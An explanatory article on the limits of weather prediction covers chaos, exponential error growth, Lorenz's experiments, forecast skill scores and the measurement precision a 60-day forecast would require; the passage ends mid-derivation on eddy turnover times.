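# Why the weather cannot be forecast two months ahead: chaos, measurement precision and the limits of prediction

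## What a weather forecast is, and what the claim says

A weather forecast is an estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure, cloud and rain at a stated place and future time. Weather services compute forecasts with models of the whole globe. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), put the useful range of the best global model at around ten days, up from seven days thirty years before. Meteorologists widely accept that this range has a limit, and the usual estimate is about two weeks for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes. A forecast for one particular day two months ahead would be far beyond that limit. They explain the limit by the growth of small errors in the description of today's atmosphere, which eventually make the forecast no better than a guess.

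### From observations to a forecast

Every forecast starts from an initial condition, also called the analysis, which is an estimate of the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure of the air everywhere on the globe at one moment. Observations alone do not supply this estimate, because weather balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys leave large gaps, and satellites measure radiation, from which the temperature and moisture of the air have to be inferred. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental centre that runs one of the leading global models. *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, passes about 60 million of them to its forecasting system. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments.

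That is still too few. ECMWF's analysis has a grid spacing of about 9 km and 137 vertical levels, which gives more than 900 million grid points. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper on forecasting directly from observations, reports that the analysis takes in a little over 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle. There is therefore roughly one observation for every 45 grid points, and each point has several unknowns.

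Data assimilation fills the gap. The centre takes its previous forecast, which already covers the whole globe, and corrects it with the new observations. In *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF*, ECMWF describes the method it has used since 1997, which amounts to finding the starting state $x$ that makes a penalty as small as possible:

$$J(x) = J_b(x) + J_o(x)$$

$J_b$ grows as $x$ departs from the previous forecast, and $J_o$ grows as $x$ departs from the observations. The model carries each candidate state forward through a 12-hour window, so a measurement taken in the afternoon can correct the estimate for that morning. The result is a compromise between the previous forecast and many imperfect measurements. It is the best estimate available, but it has small errors everywhere.

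The model then uses equations for the motion, heat and moisture of air to compute how this state will change at each grid point over a short interval, takes the result as the new state and repeats. Zhang and colleagues ran ECMWF's model with a step of 450 seconds, which makes 1,920 steps for a ten-day forecast. The model represents anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single small cloud, only through approximate formulas. ECMWF also runs a machine-learned model, which starts from the same analysis but has learned from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change.

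A computer can take 11,520 steps instead of 1,920 and print a map for day 60. The map would look like real weather, with lows and fronts in sensible places. The dispute is over whether it would match that day's actual weather any better than a map from the same date in another year would.

Because the analysis is uncertain, forecasting centres run the model many times from slightly different starting conditions. This set of forecasts, called an ensemble, typically has 50 members (Palmer, 2024, *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*). If 35 of the 50 bring rain to a town on Friday, the forecast chance of rain is about 70 per cent. The longer the members stay close together, the more predictable the state of the atmosphere appears to be.

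### How forecasters score a forecast

The lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. Forecasts get worse as the lead time increases, and we need a baseline to measure how much worse.

Forecasts are usually compared with climatology, the long-run statistics of the weather for a place and date. For a town in early July, it might consist of the average afternoon temperature, the spread around that average and the share of days with rain. It uses no information about the current state of the air, so anyone can look it up years in advance. The University of Georgia Extension's *How far out can we forecast the weather* recommends it to a parent who wants to know whether it will rain on a wedding day three months away, since no forecaster can give a good answer.

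Skill is how much better a forecast is than climatology. (The American Meteorological Society's *Weather Analysis and Forecasting* (2021) also allows other baselines, such as persistence, the assumption that today's weather will continue.) A forecast can be correct and have no skill. For example, "No snow in Rome on 15 July" will be right practically every year, but a forecast based on climatology would be the same. Skill can only be established over a long run of forecasts, because a single forecast can be right by luck.

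For whole weather maps the standard score is the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is a departure from climatology. One subtracts climatology from the forecast map and from the observed map, and correlates what is left:

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum f'a'}{\sqrt{\sum f'^2 \, \sum a'^2}}$$

Here $f'$ is the forecast anomaly at a grid point, $a'$ is the observed anomaly, and the sums run over the map. Without the subtraction, a forecast would score higher just for placing the cold air near the poles. A value of 1 means that the two patterns of anomalies match, and 0 means that they are unrelated. When the value falls below 0.6, ECMWF considers the forecast positions of synoptic-scale features (the highs, lows and fronts of a weather map, roughly 1,000 km across or more) no longer useful for forecasting. Zhang and colleagues' ten-day figure uses this threshold, applied to the height at which air pressure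 falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up.

The threshold is a convention, but a comparison of errors shows why it is about 0.6. Suppose that forecast anomalies have the same variance as real ones, $\sigma^2$, and that their correlation is $r$. The mean squared error of the forecast is then $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, while always predicting the climatological average gives a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$. The two are equal at $r = 0.5$, so a single forecast with a correlation much under 0.6 is close to the point where the climatological average would have been more accurate.

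When the correlation reaches zero, the forecast error is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, which, as ECMWF points out, is 41 per cent above the error of climatology. The error is then saturated, meaning that the forecast and the real weather, or two forecasts from nearly equal starts, differ as much as two weather states drawn at random. If saturation comes before day 60, a single model run still gives a specific forecast for that day, but its error is larger on average than if one had simply forecast the climatological average.

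Once an ensemble's members have scattered completely, the odds it gives are roughly the climatological odds, so a well-built ensemble ends up level with climatology rather than below it. *The Forecast Skill Horizon* (Buizza and Leutbecher, 2015) uses this to define the horizon as the lead time at which the ensemble's probabilities stop being better than the climatological ones. In ECMWF's forecasts, the horizon was 16 to 23 days for values at a single moment and grid point. This is longer than the ten days given by the 0.6 threshold because the test is easier to pass. A forecast that is no longer of practical use for placing a storm can still contain a little information.

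Both figures describe practical predictability, which is how far ahead one can forecast with present observations and models. It has grown for decades and may keep growing. Intrinsic predictability is how far ahead one could forecast with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect initial conditions. The word "nearly" matters because an intrinsic limit must hold even when measurement errors are very small, but must still depend on there being some error. Selz, Riemer and Craig, in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability*, call the intrinsic kind a fundamental physical limit and attribute it to interactions between scales. Their wording assumes that such a limit exists, which is one of the things a defender of the claim has to show.

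### What the claim denies

Popular versions tend to ask for too much. Cappucci, in *Study says ‘specific’ weather forecasts can’t be made more than 10 days*, an article for the *Washington Post*, invited readers to imagine a forecast for New Year's Day two months early, with exact temperature bounds and rainfall to a hundredth of an inch. Such a forecast is indeed out of reach, but rainfall to a hundredth of an inch is a tall order for tomorrow as well. The interesting claim sets a much lower bar and says that nobody can clear even that:

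*No one can name the weather of a given place on a given day, 60 days ahead, better than climatology does.*

A forecaster only needs to tell warm days from cool ones, or wet days from dry ones, somewhat more often over many attempts than is possible with an almanac. Salah Kouhen's *Why do weather forecasts go wrong?*, published by the University of Oxford, gives the example of someone with a waterpark ticket for a day a few months away, who wants to know only whether it will be warm and cannot find out.

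Official statements of this point have varied in strength. The American Meteorological Society's *Statement on Seasonal to Interannual Climate Prediction* (2001), since expired, said that deterministic prediction of day-to-day weather beyond a week or two had no scientific basis, and that people who claimed such skill were either misinformed or misrepresenting what they could do. In 2021 the society said only that forecasts of specific conditions "typically have low accuracy" at lead times between a week or two and a season. A reader could accept that description and still expect better instruments to make forecasts more accurate.

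Two other kinds of prediction are easily confused with this one, and nobody disputes that they are possible. The first is climatology, such as the prediction that July will be warmer than January in Chicago, which follows from the tilt of the Earth. The second is a forecast that a coming season is more likely than usual to be warm or wet, which can be made because the oceans change slowly and influence the air above them for months. In 2001 the American Meteorological Society gave the example of a forecast with a 45 per cent chance of a season in the warmest third of the historical record, 30 per cent for the middle third and 25 per cent for the coolest, where climatology would give 33 per cent for each.

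Seasonal forecasts qualify the claim slightly. If the odds for a whole winter shift, the odds for each day in it shift a little too, and a forecaster who knows this will do slightly better for day 60 than one who relies on climatology alone. The WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, acknowledged this in a 2002 statement. It described the weather on any given day as "entirely uncertain at long lead times", and added that slowly changing surface conditions may alter the odds for that day, much as a loaded die favours one face over many throws without revealing the next one. The claim still holds for naming a particular day's weather, because the altered odds are almost the same for the Tuesday and the Wednesday of the same week and so can't be used to tell the two apart.

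ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* makes the same distinction. Detailed forecasts of events run to day 15. From day 16 to day 42, the forecasts give the chances that a seven-day period will depart from the norm. Day 60 falls under the seasonal forecasts, which concentrate on departures from the season's usual climate.

### The argument in five premises

The case for the claim has five premises, and they are not equally secure.

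1. Small errors grow. Two states of the atmosphere that start out almost identical move apart, with errors in the large weather systems doubling in a matter of days.
2. No measurement is exact, so every initial condition contains some error.
3. The growth reaches saturation within weeks, for errors of any size that observers could realistically achieve.
4. Shrinking the initial error buys ever less time. Each further improvement adds fewer days than the one before, and the total never passes a fixed horizon.
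5. Some of the error is beyond anyone's power to remove, whatever the instrument.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that the forecast is impossible in practice. If every real analysis contains errors, and errors of that size overwhelm the forecast in a few weeks, then a forecast for day 60 is useless. This argument requires only measurements of how large the errors are and how fast they grow.

These three premises don't show that a 60-day forecast is impossible in principle, because someone could accept them all and answer that we should measure better. Premise 1 describes sensitive dependence, the defining feature of chaos. In a simple chaotic system, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by about the same amount of time. Kouhen makes this point with a double pendulum, a pendulum hung from another pendulum. With ever more accurate measurements, one could extend the forecast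 of its motion arbitrarily far. Palmer says the same of the three-equation model of chaos that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. If the atmosphere behaved like these systems, a 60-day forecast might require absurdly precise measurements, but it would be possible in principle.

The stronger conclusion needs premise 4 or premise 5. Premise 4 is that forecasts have a finite time limit that cannot be extended by reducing the initial error, however small it becomes. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect to distinguish it from ordinary chaos. The American Meteorological Society relied on this premise in 2001 when it wrote that initial errors overwhelm the forecast after one to two weeks "no matter how small they are assumed to be". The society explained this by citing Lorenz's discovery of sensitive dependence, which does not by itself support the premise. Palmer grants that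 no one has proved whether the equations of fluid flow have this property.

Premise 5 supports the claim in a different way. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay on what even a very great intelligence could not predict, argues that thermal noise and quantum effects set a minimum measurement error that no instrument can get below. With that minimum, ordinary chaos would limit forecasts even if premise 4 were false.

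Either premise still needs a number showing that the limit is shorter than two months. A horizon fixed at 90 days would be a limit in principle, but it would allow a 60-day forecast. So would an error floor so low that its effects took three months to show up on a weather map.

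## Exponential error growth and the precision a two-month forecast would need

A typing shortcut contributed a good deal to the study of error growth in weather models. In the late 1950s Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was running a simple computer model of the atmosphere with only 12 variables. He wanted to see part of a run in more detail, so he stopped the machine, typed in a line of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted it. An hour later the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the new figures looked nothing like the old ones.

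Lorenz suspected a weak vacuum tube, but a fault would have caused a sudden break, and his own account describes a gradual one. In that account, quoted in *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), the two runs agreed at first, then differed by one unit in the last printed decimal place, then by several units, then in the place before that. The difference doubled about every four days until all resemblance had gone "somewhere in the second month". The cause was rounding, as the computer worked with six decimal places but printed three. *The butterfly that broke the forecast* (2026) gives an example in which Lorenz typed 0.506 where the machine had held 0.506127, a change of about one part in 4,000.

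*The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) dates the episode to 1959. *Edward Norton Lorenz* (Emanuel, 2011) gives 1961, which must be too late, because Lorenz described the result at a symposium in Tokyo in 1960. Lewis and Lakshmivarahan also report that he concluded that if the atmosphere behaved like the model, nobody could forecast the weather months ahead, because no one measures the air precisely enough.

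### Why weather that never repeats is unstable

Twelve numbers are a poor stand-in for the atmosphere. At the Tokyo symposium Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer forecasting, asked what would happen in a system with many more variables. Lorenz went the other way and looked for the simplest system that would behave like this. He found it in a model of convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, that the meteorologist Barry Saltzman had developed. In one of Saltzman's runs four of the seven variables died away and the other three never settled down. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, kept those three:

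$$\dot X = -\sigma X + \sigma Y, \qquad \dot Y = -XZ + rX - Y, \qquad \dot Z = XY - bZ$$

The dots stand for rates of change. $X$ is how strongly the fluid overturns, $Y$ is the temperature difference between rising and sinking currents, and $Z$ is how far the temperature profile departs from a straight line between bottom and top. Lorenz set $\sigma = 10$, $b = 8/3$ and the heating strength $r = 28$. Steady overturning becomes unstable once $r$ passes 24.74. At $r = 28$ the fluid turns one way for a while, reverses, and reverses again after an irregular number of swings, although the equations contain nothing random.

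Lorenz listed the successive peaks of $Z$ and found that each peak fixed the next one almost exactly. He simplified the relation to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1:

$$M_{n+1} = \begin{cases} 2M_n & \text{if } M_n < \tfrac12 \\ 2 - 2M_n & \text{if } M_n > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

If the first number is off by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the number $k$ steps later is off by $2^k\varepsilon$. In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, so each step uses up one digit of the starting value. (In the upper half of the range the step also swaps the zeros and ones, but this doesn't change how many digits are lost.) Someone who knows the starting value to 20 binary digits, or about six decimal places, can follow the sequence for 20 steps, with less precision each time. After that the value could be anything between 0 and 1.

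The 1963 paper also contains a general argument that does not depend on these equations. It applies to any system whose variables stay within fixed bounds, whose present state determines its future, and in which nearby states have nearby futures over any fixed stretch of time. Because its variables are bounded, such a system must eventually return very close to a state it has already been in. Suppose that its motion is stable, meaning that any state that starts close enough to it stays close forever. Then whatever follows the return must stay close to what followed the first visit, and the system will keep repeating its own history, at least approximately. A system of this kind that never falls into such a repetition is therefore unstable, so two states that differ imperceptibly can have quite different futures.

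The proof applies to motion that keeps returning near its own past states. Lorenz separately considered motion that contains a temporary phase and never returns to where it began. Such motion can in theory be stable, but its stability fades with time. If the atmosphere moved this way, Lorenz remarked, forecasters "ought to master long-range forecasting as soon as possible", because the task would get harder the longer they waited.

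Lorenz acknowledged that applying the theorem to the atmosphere takes further assumptions. One is that the atmosphere never repeats itself, which no finite record of observations can prove. He offered a second argument that does not require the atmosphere to be deterministic. If two past states were so alike that observers could not have told them apart, but different weather followed, then no method that relied on those observations could have given the right forecast both times. Such a pair is hard to find. The statistician Leonard Smith (2003), in *Predictability and Chaos*, reports that the estimated time for the global atmosphere to return to nearly the same state is longer than the expected lifetime of the universe. Without a pair, the second argument does not rule out some undiscovered method of very-long-range forecasting, so the case for instability in the real atmosphere rests mainly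 on models.

The theorem also gives no time scale. Lorenz left open how long "very-long-range" is for the atmosphere, writing that "conceivably it could be a few days or a few centuries". Ruling out a forecast for day 60 requires knowing how fast errors grow.

### From a growth rate to a horizon

The standard measure of the rate is the Lyapunov exponent. Take a starting state and a second state a small distance $\varepsilon_0$ away, let both evolve, and write $\varepsilon(t)$ for the distance between them after time $t$. The largest Lyapunov exponent is

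$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\varepsilon_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{|\varepsilon(t)|}{|\varepsilon_0|}$$

The inner limit makes the starting error so small that it never comes near saturation. The outer limit averages the growth over all the states the system passes through. A bounded deterministic system with a positive $\lambda$ is chaotic by definition.

With natural logarithms, the doubling time is $t_d = \ln 2/\lambda$. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (Vannitsem, 2017) gives the exponents of a global model with 1,449 variables. The largest is 0.23 per day, so the doubling time is about three days. A system has one exponent per variable, and in this model 102 were positive, so a small error could grow in 102 independent ways. With logarithms to base 2, the exponent is in bits per day, and 0.23 per day becomes about one bit every three days.

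If an error grows steadily at this rate, then after time $t$ it is $E(t) = E_0\,2^{t/t_d}$. A forecast stops being acceptable when the error reaches the largest value the user can tolerate, $E_{\text{tol}}$. Solving for the time gives the horizon:

$$T = t_d\,\log_2\frac{E_{\text{tol}}}{E_0}$$

Lorenz's rerun can be used to check the formula. The initial error in the number from the example was 0.000127, and differences doubled every four days. If the two runs lose all resemblance when they differ by about 0.5, roughly the size of the number itself, the formula gives $4 \times \log_2(0.5/0.000127)$, or 48 days. With an error of 0.0005, the largest that rounding to three decimals can produce, it gives 40 days. Both fall in the second month, which is when Lorenz remembered the resemblance disappearing. Three more correct decimals would have delayed the divergence by another 40 days.

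The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Each halving of the initial error extends it by the same amount, the time the error takes to double.

A quoted doubling time can refer to the amplitude of the error, which is in the units of the forecast, such as degrees or metres, or to its variance, which is the square of the amplitude. When the amplitude doubles, the variance quadruples, so the variance doubles in half the time. The same factor of 2 appears in *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* (2022), which matches an error law that Lorenz wrote for amplitude to one that Cecil Leith wrote for variance. If the amplitude doubles every 5 days, it doubles 12 times by day 60. Someone who mistakenly used the variance doubling time of 2.5 days would count 24 doublings and demand initial conditions 4,096 times more accurate than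 necessary. Lorenz (1975) avoided the ambiguity by writing that errors "double in amplitude every four days". All the doubling times below are for amplitude.

### How the growth levels off

Exponential growth can't continue for ever, because two weather maps can only differ so much. Lorenz allowed for this by subtracting a term that becomes important as the error gets large:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = aE - bE^2$$

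While $E$ is small the second term is negligible and the error grows exponentially at rate $a$. The two terms cancel when $E$ reaches $a/b$, which is the saturation error $E_\infty$. *Revisiting Lorenz's Error Growth Models* (2024) identifies this as the logistic equation, which also describes a population that runs out of room. Its solution is

$$\frac{E}{E_\infty - E} = \frac{E_0}{E_\infty - E_0}\,e^{at}$$

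The quantity on the left, rather than the error itself, doubles at regular intervals. Large errors therefore take longer to double than small ones.

Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, fitted the equation to differences in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface between pairs of ECMWF forecasts made on different days for the same date. The fit gave a saturation error of about 110 m and a doubling time for small errors of 2.4 days. The smallest differences in the data, about 25 m, took around 3.5 days to double. The solution above gives 3.6 days for growth from 25 m to 50 m, so the equation matches the data well in this range. Magnusson (2026), in *Perspective Paper on Lorenz (1982)*, applies the same method to recent ECMWF forecasts.

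The levelling off of error growth makes little difference to how far ahead a forecast can reach. If the tolerable error is half the saturation error and the initial error is tiny, the forecast lasts one doubling time longer than it would under pure exponential growth.

The growth of very small errors is much less certain. Lorenz's smallest differences were already nearly a quarter of the saturation error, so his doubling time for "small" errors is an extrapolation. He warned that other curves would fit his data about as well, and Vannitsem calls the equation a rough approximation. *Logit–Koopman coordinates for scale-resolved forecast-error growth in a three-level Lorenz-96 system* (2026) sets out several alternatives, including the Gompertz law, under which the growth rate keeps rising as the error shrinks. The choice of law drastically changes how much forecast time extra precision gains.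 Halving a small error gains a fixed amount of time under the logistic law, but under the Gompertz law each equal gain requires squaring the error, measured as a fraction of saturation, from a hundredth to a ten-thousandth to a hundred-millionth. A precision requirement that assumes a constant doubling time is therefore too lenient if small errors grow faster than large ones.

### What day 60 would require

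Suppose that a user will accept a temperature error of 5 °C on day 60. This is generous. In a town where daily temperatures scatter around the average for the date with a standard deviation of 5 °C, someone who always forecast the average would do equally well. The horizon formula, turned round, gives the accuracy that the start must have:

$$E_0 = \frac{5\ ^\circ\text{C}}{2^{\,60/t_d}}$$

| Doubling time | Doublings by day 60 | Growth of the error | Accuracy needed at the start | Height over which air temperature typically changes by that much |
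|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 12 | 4,096 times | 0.001 °C | about 20 cm |
| 2.4 days | 25 | 34 million times | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ °C | about 0.02 mm |
| 1 day | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ times | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ °C | less than the width of a proton |

The five-day estimate comes from the early global circulation models, and the 2.4-day estimate from Lorenz in 1982. The last column uses the average fall of temperature with height in the lower atmosphere, 6.5 °C per kilometre, to show roughly how precisely one would have to know a thermometer's height, even if the thermometer were perfect. The levelling-off term relaxes these requirements a little. The saturation error in the same town is about 7 °C, which makes the required accuracy in each row 3.4 times less strict. In the first row, it becomes 0.004 °C instead of 0.001 °C.

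Errors of the size that forecasts start with now must take longer than a day to double. If they doubled daily, a ten-day forecast with the same 5 °C tolerance would have to start from temperatures accurate to 0.005 °C, and forecasters make useful ten-day forecasts from much less accurate ones. The one-day row becomes relevant only if errors much smaller than today's grow much faster. There is reason to think they do, because *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) puts the doubling time at a few minutes for structures as small as thunderstorms.

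A good thermometer on a weather balloon is accurate to a few tenths of a degree. The best laboratory thermometers can reach a thousandth of a degree under controlled conditions. The first row of the table requires laboratory accuracy everywhere in the atmosphere at once, and comparable accuracy in wind, pressure and humidity. The second row requires accuracy several thousand times better. At the accuracy required by the third row, the random motion of molecules would make it unclear what "the temperature of the air" meant.

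Better thermometers would not fill the gaps between them. ECMWF's analysis has about one observation for every 45 grid points. If those 45 points lay side by side on one level, with a grid spacing of 9 km, the observations would be some 60 km apart. Even if every reading were perfect, the forecaster would still have to guess the temperature between sites, which can easily differ by a degree. In 1982 Lorenz thought it unlikely that any regular observing network would ever record such small features in detail over the whole globe.

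The table also assumes a perfect model. *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics* describes how Dalcher and Kalnay added a constant source of error to Lorenz's equation to represent the model's faults. With this addition, the error grows even if the forecast starts with no error. A model that introduced an error of 0.001 °C on the first day would use up practically the whole allowance in the table's first row.

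### Why more computing power does not help

Computers can carry enough digits for a two-month forecast, so the precision of their arithmetic is not the obstacle. Lorenz's machine used 32-bit numbers. Ordinary modern arithmetic carries 53 significant binary digits, and software can carry thousands.

With a doubling time of 2.4 days, errors double 25 times by day 60, so the forecast loses 25 binary digits of accuracy. A reading good to 0.3 °C falls about 21 binary digits short of the accuracy in the table. The programmer can fill the missing places with zeros, as Lorenz did when he typed 0.506, but the computer will then calculate the future of an atmosphere slightly different from ours.

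Running the model with every possible value for the missing digits would not help either. One of the runs would presumably be very close to the real future, but forecasters could not tell which one from the information available at the start. By day 60, the runs in this enormous ensemble would have spread over more or less all the weather that the climate allows.

Past observations contain information about the missing digits of today's state. Data assimilation already uses this information, and more computing power can improve the analysis to some extent. However, Smith explains that the current state of a chaotic system observed with some uncertainty provably remains uncertain, even if the forecaster has a perfect model and an infinitely long record of past observations. There is always a set of states that fit every observation and that the system could be in. Smith calls these indistinguishable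 states, and the ideal forecast is an ensemble drawn from them.

Faster computers are still useful because they allow finer grids, which reduce model errors, and larger ensembles, which give better estimates of the odds.

Computer rounding error is a less serious problem for this evidence than it might seem, as Motter and Campbell explain. Every step of a simulation involves some rounding, and chaos amplifies the error, so the computed run drifts away from the exact solution with the same start. But for a given stretch of time, another exact solution with a slightly different start stays close to the computed run throughout. Mathematicians call this shadowing. Both of Lorenz's runs were therefore equally good samples of how his model behaves.

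### Expensive or impossible

Exponential error growth does not show that a 60-day forecast is impossible. Emanuel notes that for simple chaotic systems, such as Lorenz's three equations, one can compute accurate solutions "as far in the future as one likes" if the initial error is small enough.

Because errors grow exponentially, small extensions of a forecast's range require large reductions in its initial errors. Extending the ten-day range of today's best model to 60 days would require initial errors about 1,000 times smaller if errors double every 5 days, and about 1.9 million times smaller if they double every 2.4 days. Going from 60 days to 120 would require a further 4,096-fold or 34-million-fold reduction, respectively.

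How far out of reach the required precision is depends heavily on the doubling time. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere to a thousandth of a degree, but some instruments are that accurate, so an optimist could call the first row of the table a problem of money and engineering. That is harder to argue for the second row. In neither case does the arithmetic show that the required precision is impossible to reach.

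In 1982 Lorenz rejected the inference that, with a doubling time of three days, halving the observational errors would extend forecasts by three days, because the models behind that doubling time left out the uncertainty in squall lines, thunderstorms and smaller features, whose errors double in hours or minutes. He called halving the observational errors "a rather costly but not impossible task". *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) states that the forecast horizon is finite in principle if the growth rate rises fast enough as errors shrink. Whether the atmosphere meets this condition depends on its small scales and cannot be determined from the Lyapunov exponent of a large-scale model.

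### Smith's objection

Smith thinks even the practical argument overstates the limits chaos places on predictability, which he calls "much less severe than generally imagined". This is because the Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small errors over infinitely long times. Forecasters have finite errors and lead times, and an error need not grow exponentially over any particular period.

Smith gives two examples of systems with the same exponent as one in which errors double at every step. In the first, the error stays constant in half the steps and quadruples in the other half. In the second, it halves in nine steps out of ten and grows by a factor of $2^{19}$, about half a million, in the tenth. Both average one doubling per step. Forecasts of the second system would be very good most of the time but occasionally very bad.

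Errors grow just as unevenly in Lorenz's three equations. Depending on where the system is, a small error can double within one unit of the model's time or take more than seven. In some regions every small error shrinks, so a forecast becomes more accurate for a while. This unevenness also makes it less reliable to calculate a time from an average growth rate, as the horizon formula does. Smith points out that one can construct chaotic systems with a Lyapunov exponent above one and an arbitrarily long average doubling time. *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents* similarly concludes that the early growth of an error depends on local growth rates and on how one measures the distance between two states, so a universal doubling time is less useful than people commonly believe.

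Judging a forecast by a fixed tolerance such as 5 °C can also miss information that the forecast still contains. Smith shows an ensemble for Lorenz's model that has split into two groups. Its spread is larger than that of states picked at random, and its average is a state the system cannot be in, yet the ensemble still gives better odds than climatology.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to the atmosphere. In a 12-variable model, Vannitsem found local growth rates between about −1 and +1 per day, with a standard deviation roughly twice the Lyapunov exponent. In the model with 1,449 variables, the rates varied much less and were nearly always positive. Vannitsem leaves open whether the variation keeps shrinking in still larger models, though real forecasts are more reliable in some weather situations than in others. The variation can also make the average error grow faster, because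 cases with rapid growth dominate the average. In the 12-variable model, the average error grew, at its fastest, at more than twice the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent.

An initial error of 0.5 °C reaches 5 °C after just over three doublings, or about five if error growth levels off. For a forecast to last two months, errors would have to take at least 12 days on average to double, four times as long as in Vannitsem's larger model, and the atmosphere would have to stay in unusually predictable states throughout. Smith argues only that chaos permits some accurate forecasts well into the medium range, and that ensembles can identify them in advance. He accepts that very accurate forecasts of the very distant future are not possible.

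## How errors spread from small scales to large ones

The horizon formula treats forecast error as a single number with a single doubling time. In the atmosphere, however, errors in the position of a cloud and of a depression grow at different speeds, and errors in the clouds can lead to errors in the depressions. In 1969 Lorenz worked out what this might imply for a fluid with eddies (swirls) of every size, and his conclusion is premise 4 of the argument.

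Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some deterministic fluid systems are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Two states of such a system that initially differ by a small observational error will, within a finite time, differ as much as two randomly chosen states, and reducing the error does not lengthen that time.

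Lorenz's 1969 remark about indeterminism makes sense in terms of a test for whether a system is deterministic. An experimenter would start the system many times from nearly identical states and check that the outcomes become more alike as the starting states do. Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 passes this test at any lead time. The fluids he described in 1969 fail it beyond the prediction horizon. Past that point, the outcomes are no more alike than states chosen at random, unless the starting states are exactly the same, which no experimenter can arrange.

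Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, turn this into a definition. Let $T(\varepsilon)$ be the time for which a forecast stays acceptable when it starts with an error of size $\varepsilon$. Then there are two possibilities:

$$\lim_{\varepsilon\to 0} T(\varepsilon) = \infty \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0} T(\varepsilon) = T_{\max} < \infty$$

If sensitive dependence were the only obstacle, the forecast horizon would grow without bound as the error $\varepsilon$ shrank towards zero, but premise 4 asserts that it approaches a finite limit, $T_{\max}$. A forecast with no error would be good for ever, so the horizon jumps from $T_{\max}$ to infinity when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. Palmer calls this a singular limit. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* traces such warnings back to Thompson in 1957 and Robinson in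 1967, so Lorenz was not the first to suspect something like this.

### What the butterfly talk meant

*The real butterfly effect* (2020), a blog post on the history of the phrase, reports that the 1969 paper mentions a sea gull's wings. The butterfly appeared in 1972 in the title of a famous talk, which asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil sets off a tornado in Texas. The chair of the conference session suggested that title.

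Lorenz (1972), in *Predictability*, left open whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could cause a tornado in Texas. He pointed out that if one flap can cause a tornado, so can every other flap, and that a flap can just as well prevent one. He thought that tiny disturbances do not change how often tornadoes occur, and at most change their order. Even this was doubtful for a flap in Brazil and tornadoes in Texas, because the disturbance might spread only through turbulent air and might never cross the equator.

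In his talk, Lorenz said that errors in the coarse pattern of the weather double in about three days, while errors in the fine structure, such as the positions of individual clouds, double in hours or less. The fine-scale errors matter even though nobody tries to forecast individual clouds ten days ahead, because once they are large enough, they produce errors in the coarse pattern, which then grow as though they had been there from the start. Halving the errors in the fine structure, which Lorenz called "a formidable task", would therefore extend a forecast of the coarse pattern only by hours or less. He described the finding that errors spread from the fine structure to the coarse pattern as less firmly established than the others.

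*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) gives rough sizes for these errors. Errors in the smallest scales reach their maximum within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused large-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, and these then double every three days. In the town from the temperature example, where errors level off at about 7 °C, an error of 1 °C would take just under 12 days to reach the tolerance of 5 °C. The forecast would therefore fail after about 13 days, even if the forecaster had known the large-scale weather perfectly at the start.

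People use "butterfly effect" for several of these ideas. *Three Kinds of Butterfly Effects*, on Encyclopedia.pub, separates them by the year of Lorenz's work: sensitive dependence (1963), the finite-time limit (1969) and a tiny disturbance with distant consequences (1972).

### Why the times add up to a finite total

Whether prediction has a finite-time limit depends on how quickly small eddies turn over compared with large ones, which depends on how much energy the small eddies have.

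Meteorologists use a spectrum $E(k)$ to describe how energy is distributed among eddies of different sizes. The wavenumber $k$ is inversely proportional to eddy size. Over a wide range of sizes, the spectrum is often close to a power law, $E(k) \propto k^{-p}$, and a larger $p$ means the energy falls off faster towards small scales.

Eddies near wavenumber $k$ have a kinetic energy of roughly $kE(k)$ per unit of mass, so their speed is roughly $\sqrt{kE(k)}$. Their size is roughly $1/k$. Dividing size by speed gives the eddy turnover time, the time in which a swirl turns over once and loses its shape:

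$$\tau(k) \sim \frac{1}{k\sqrt{kE(k)}} \propto k^{-(3-p)/2}$$

ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) takes an eddy's turnover time as the time an error needs to spread from eddies of that size to eddies twice as large. An error that starts in very small eddies must pass through every size in between to reach large ones, so the total time is the sum of the turnover times at each doubling.

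Halving the size of an eddy multiplies its turnover time by $2^{-(3-p)/2}$. For $p = 5/3$, the standard value for three-dimensional turbulence, this factor is $2^{-2/3}$, or 0.63. If the largest eddies take a time $\tau_0$ to turn over, the total is

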